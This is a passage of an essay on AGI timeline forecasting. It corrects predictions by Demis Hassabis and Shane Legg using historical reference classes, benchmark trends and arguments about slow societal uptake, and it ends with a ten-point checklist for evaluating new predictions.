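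Forecasts of human-level AI are probably vaguer now than they were in 1967. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI stopped mentioning the physical world once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with objects. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", but Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

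Experts who answer the same question may have different events in mind. AI Impacts gives an example from Alexander Kruel's 2011 and 2012 interviews, which asked about machines roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on the same principles as a person, whatever it can do. Nils Nilsson preferred to say when machines could do about 80% of human jobs. A survey with no room for comments would have averaged their dates without showing that they referred to different events.

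Some researchers have tried to set a fixed definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, does this with psychological tests. People can object to the choice of tests and still agree on a model's score.

### The argument for discounting today's experts

People who say "they were wrong before" usually leave most of the argument unstated. In full, it has four premises:

1. The founders' dates were nearly always too early.
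2. The founders were typical of the experts of their time.
3. Whatever made them early affects today's experts about as strongly.
4. Nothing more recent or more specific is a better guide.

If all of these are true, today's experts are probably early by a similar factor.

The founders' dates were certainly too early. Whether they were typical is much more doubtful, because people quote predictions selectively and the respondents to the 1972 poll were far more cautious. Multiplying a modern survey result by 2.2 therefore corrects it for errors that famous individuals made. The correction is easier to defend for a forecast by a famous individual such as Hassabis.

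A second objection is that forecasters now have something to measure. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared how quickly METR's time horizon for software tasks was doubling. It had historically doubled about every 210 days, but in 2025 it was doubling about every 135. In May 2026 the longest published horizon at 80% success was 3.1 hours. If Greenblatt's rates, which are for 50% success, also apply at 80%, the time needed to reach a 40-hour working week is easy to calculate:

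doublings needed = log2(40 / 3.1) = 3.7

at 135 days each: 3.7 × 135 = about 500 days, or September 2027

at 210 days each: 3.7 × 210 = about 780 days, or June 2028

Simon had no measured trend to rely on in 1957. Moravec had one for computing prices. Such a trend is good evidence about the thing it measures, but it was little help in predicting when a robot would clear a table.

The recent record is a more serious problem for the argument, because many of the errors were underestimates. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 23% at the end of 2026. Most experts expected a much lower score, but models reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief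 executive, was one of the few people to foresee AI's results in mathematics. Marcus had called that forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

Shannon gave one reason for such mistakes in 1963, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He wrote that people extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative". Todd thinks he made much the same mistake. He had assumed that a score that rose from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when the same growth rate would take it from 10% to 20%.

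Defenders of the discount can answer that doing well on benchmarks doesn't show that AI can do a job. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones, and nearly all the surprises above come from tests, theorems or revenue. Many of the predictions also still come from the people with the most to gain from early dates.

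Another reply is that the last part of a task may be the hardest. Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, quotes Hassabis as saying that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet". Legg had described a similar gap in his interview with Patel, saying that models had something like working memory and something like lifelong knowledge but could not remember a name the next day. He thought fixing this would need a change of design, not just a larger model.

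A few missing abilities can delay the whole. Suppose a machine still lacks ten abilities, and each has a 90% chance of arriving within three years, independently of the others:

0.9^10 = 0.35

If ten abilities each have about a 90 percent chance of arriving within three years, and the chances are independent, the chance of having all ten by then is only about one in three. The true figure would be higher because real abilities are not independent, and one discovery may supply several. AI is also speeding up the research, which the founders' machines never did.

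These replies justify some doubt about dates for a machine that can do a whole job. They are much less convincing against forecasts of test scores or theorems, where discounting recent predictions would have made them less accurate.

### What Hassabis and Legg have predicted

In October 2026 Hassabis told Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal that AGI was close (InternetUA, *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ*, 2026). Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, quotes him as saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", but gives the range of two to three years only in paraphrase. Some headlines still called him DeepMind's chief executive, a job he had given up in August (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026).

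His AGI forecast changed quickly during the year. The Paper reports that in April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and that in June he said three to five years, with an error of no more than one year. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that in May he said four years or sooner. The far end of his range was 2031 in June and 2029 in October. October's whole range fits inside June's margin of error, so he changed his mind less than the headlines implied. His dates moved closer, while I. J. Good's kept receding.

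An older remark by Hassabis is harder to grade because he set no standard that could have shown it to be wrong. Fortune (2023) quoted him in May of that year as expecting "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", and the models of 2026 fit that description.

He now defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to the strict reading of human-level AI. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which researchers train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Passing would be impressive, but almost no physicist of 1911 could have done it, and a machine that passed might still be unable to do an office job.

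Legg predicts an easier event, "minimal AGI". In November 2026 Digg reported, in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, that he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, drawing on an earlier interview, defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which Legg expected three to six years later, also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories.

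Under Legg's strict test for minimal AGI, a machine must pass a large set of ordinary human tasks, and then teams with full access to the system must search for months without finding a weak point. No model would have passed in December 2026, since the best ones still made mistakes with simple pictures. Marcus complains that Legg quietly changed his definition from an earlier one. If so, the 2011 and 2026 forecasts may not be about the same machine, although Legg gave Patel much the same definition that he uses now.

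### Correcting the two forecasts

To correct Hassabis's range, multiply both ends by a timing ratio from some earlier set of forecasts. With the founders' strict median:

2 × 2.2 = 4.4 years, or early 2031

3 × 2.2 = 6.6 years, or mid-2033

Legg gave a probability, so his forecast needs a different method. He made it 1.1 years before the start of 2028. If everything takes 2.2 times as long as he thinks, those 1.1 years will bring only as much progress as he expects in half a year. Assume, for simplicity, that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any month if it hasn't arrived already. His 65% then leaves a 35% chance of no AGI by 2028, and the corrected chance of success is:

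1 − 0.35^(1 / 2.2) = 0.38

The same calculations with other reference classes, the sets of past cases used to judge a new forecast, give very different answers:

| Reference class | Timing ratio | Hassabis's 2–3 years becomes | AGI arrives | Legg's 65% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 2–3 | 2028–2029 | 65% |
| Founders, strict median | At least 2.2 | At least 4.4–6.6 | 2031–2033 or later | 38% or less |
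| Turing's five-minute test | 1.28–1.5 | 2.6–4.5 | 2029–2031 | 50–56% |
| Simon on chess | 4–4.9 | 8–14.7 | 2034–2041 | 19–23% |
| *AI 2027*, August 2026 grading | 1.1–1.4 | 2.2–4.2 | 2029–2031 | 53–62% |
| Heads of AI companies, 2025–2026 | 1–3 | 2–9 | 2028–2035 | 30–65% |
| Surveyed researchers on new theorems | 0.2–0.27 | 0.4–0.8 | 2027 | 98–99% |

Hassabis's single remark can therefore turn into any date from 2027 to 2041. The choice of reference class matters more than anything he said.

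Multiplying is based on the assumption that errors grow with the length of a forecast, so that a two-year forecast will miss by less than a twenty-year one. A grader could instead add the founders' typical delay, which was at least 26 years on the strict readings, and arrive at 2054 or later. Adding is hard to defend for a forecast this short, because it would also push back a prediction for next week by 26 years. But Simon's ten-year predictions show that a forecaster who sets a short deadline is not always close to the goal.

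The heads of AI companies are probably the best match, because they are the same sort of people as Hassabis, predicting the same technology within a few years of each other. But their ratio comes from only one writer's summary of promises made for the next few months. It also produces a seven-year range, which doesn't rule out Hassabis's date but gives little reason to rely on that date. The survey of theorems is recent but is the worst match, because the respondents weren't predicting their own work and mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check.

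### When capability outruns its effects

Hassabis also forecasts AI's consequences, saying in June that its effect would be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast, packing a century of change into a decade. That forecast could be wrong even if AGI arrives when he expects.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how quickly society does. This argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, which both transformed the world, and does not use "normal" to mean that their effects were small.

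Kapoor and his colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor's group thinks people on both sides stop their analysis too soon, either assuming that superintelligence will remove this obstacle or treating it as permanent. The group would rather ask whether regulators could speed up testing, for instance by accepting some tests done in computer simulations.

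Hassabis's own company illustrates the delay. DeepMind made its AlphaFold breakthrough in 2020 and spun off Isomorphic in 2021 to turn such results into medicines. In October 2026 Isomorphic was still preparing its first trial in people, which it hoped to begin by the end of the year. Any approved drug will come years after that.

Evidence from the wider economy so far supports the same conclusion. Todd agrees that AI has not had large effects on GDP or employment, although he and most other forecasters underestimated almost everything else. AI revenue, which is an effect outside the laboratory, grew faster than forecasters expected. That fits the view of Kapoor and his colleagues less well, though companies can evidently buy a new tool much faster than they can reorganise around it.

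### A checklist for a new prediction

1. **Find the original words and their date.** Check whether the number is a quotation or a reporter's paraphrase, and what job the speaker held at the time.
2. **Name the event that would settle it, and who would judge.** Legg's months of searching for weak points is a usable test. "Very general systems" is not.
3. **Write down the easiest and hardest fair readings before looking at the evidence.** If they could come true years apart, grade them as separate forecasts.
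4. **Ask what kind of date it is.** In Legg's 2011 forecast the most likely year was 2025, the median about 2027 and the mean 2028. The writers of *AI 2027* chose their single most likely year, which was earlier than their median.
5. **Separate the ability from the product, and both from the effect on society.** A forecast of new medicines has to allow for clinical trials as well as for better models.
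6. **Find out what the date rests on.** If it is a trend, check what the trend measures and how far it has to continue. If the forecast also needs an invention, such as continual learning, nobody can read the date of that off a graph.
7. **Look up the forecaster's earlier dates.** See whether they came true, and whether the predicted year has moved closer or further away.
8. **Consider who gains if people believe it, and who chose to repeat it.** Then look for a survey from the same year, to see how unusual the opinion is.
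9. **Correct it with at least three reference classes.** Prefer past forecasts of similar length, about similar tasks, by similar people. If the answers differ by a decade, report the decade.
10. **Pick something that should happen sooner if the forecast is right.** Someone who accepts Hassabis's range should expect models that learn on the job from month to month by about the end of 2027, and should move the date back if there are none.
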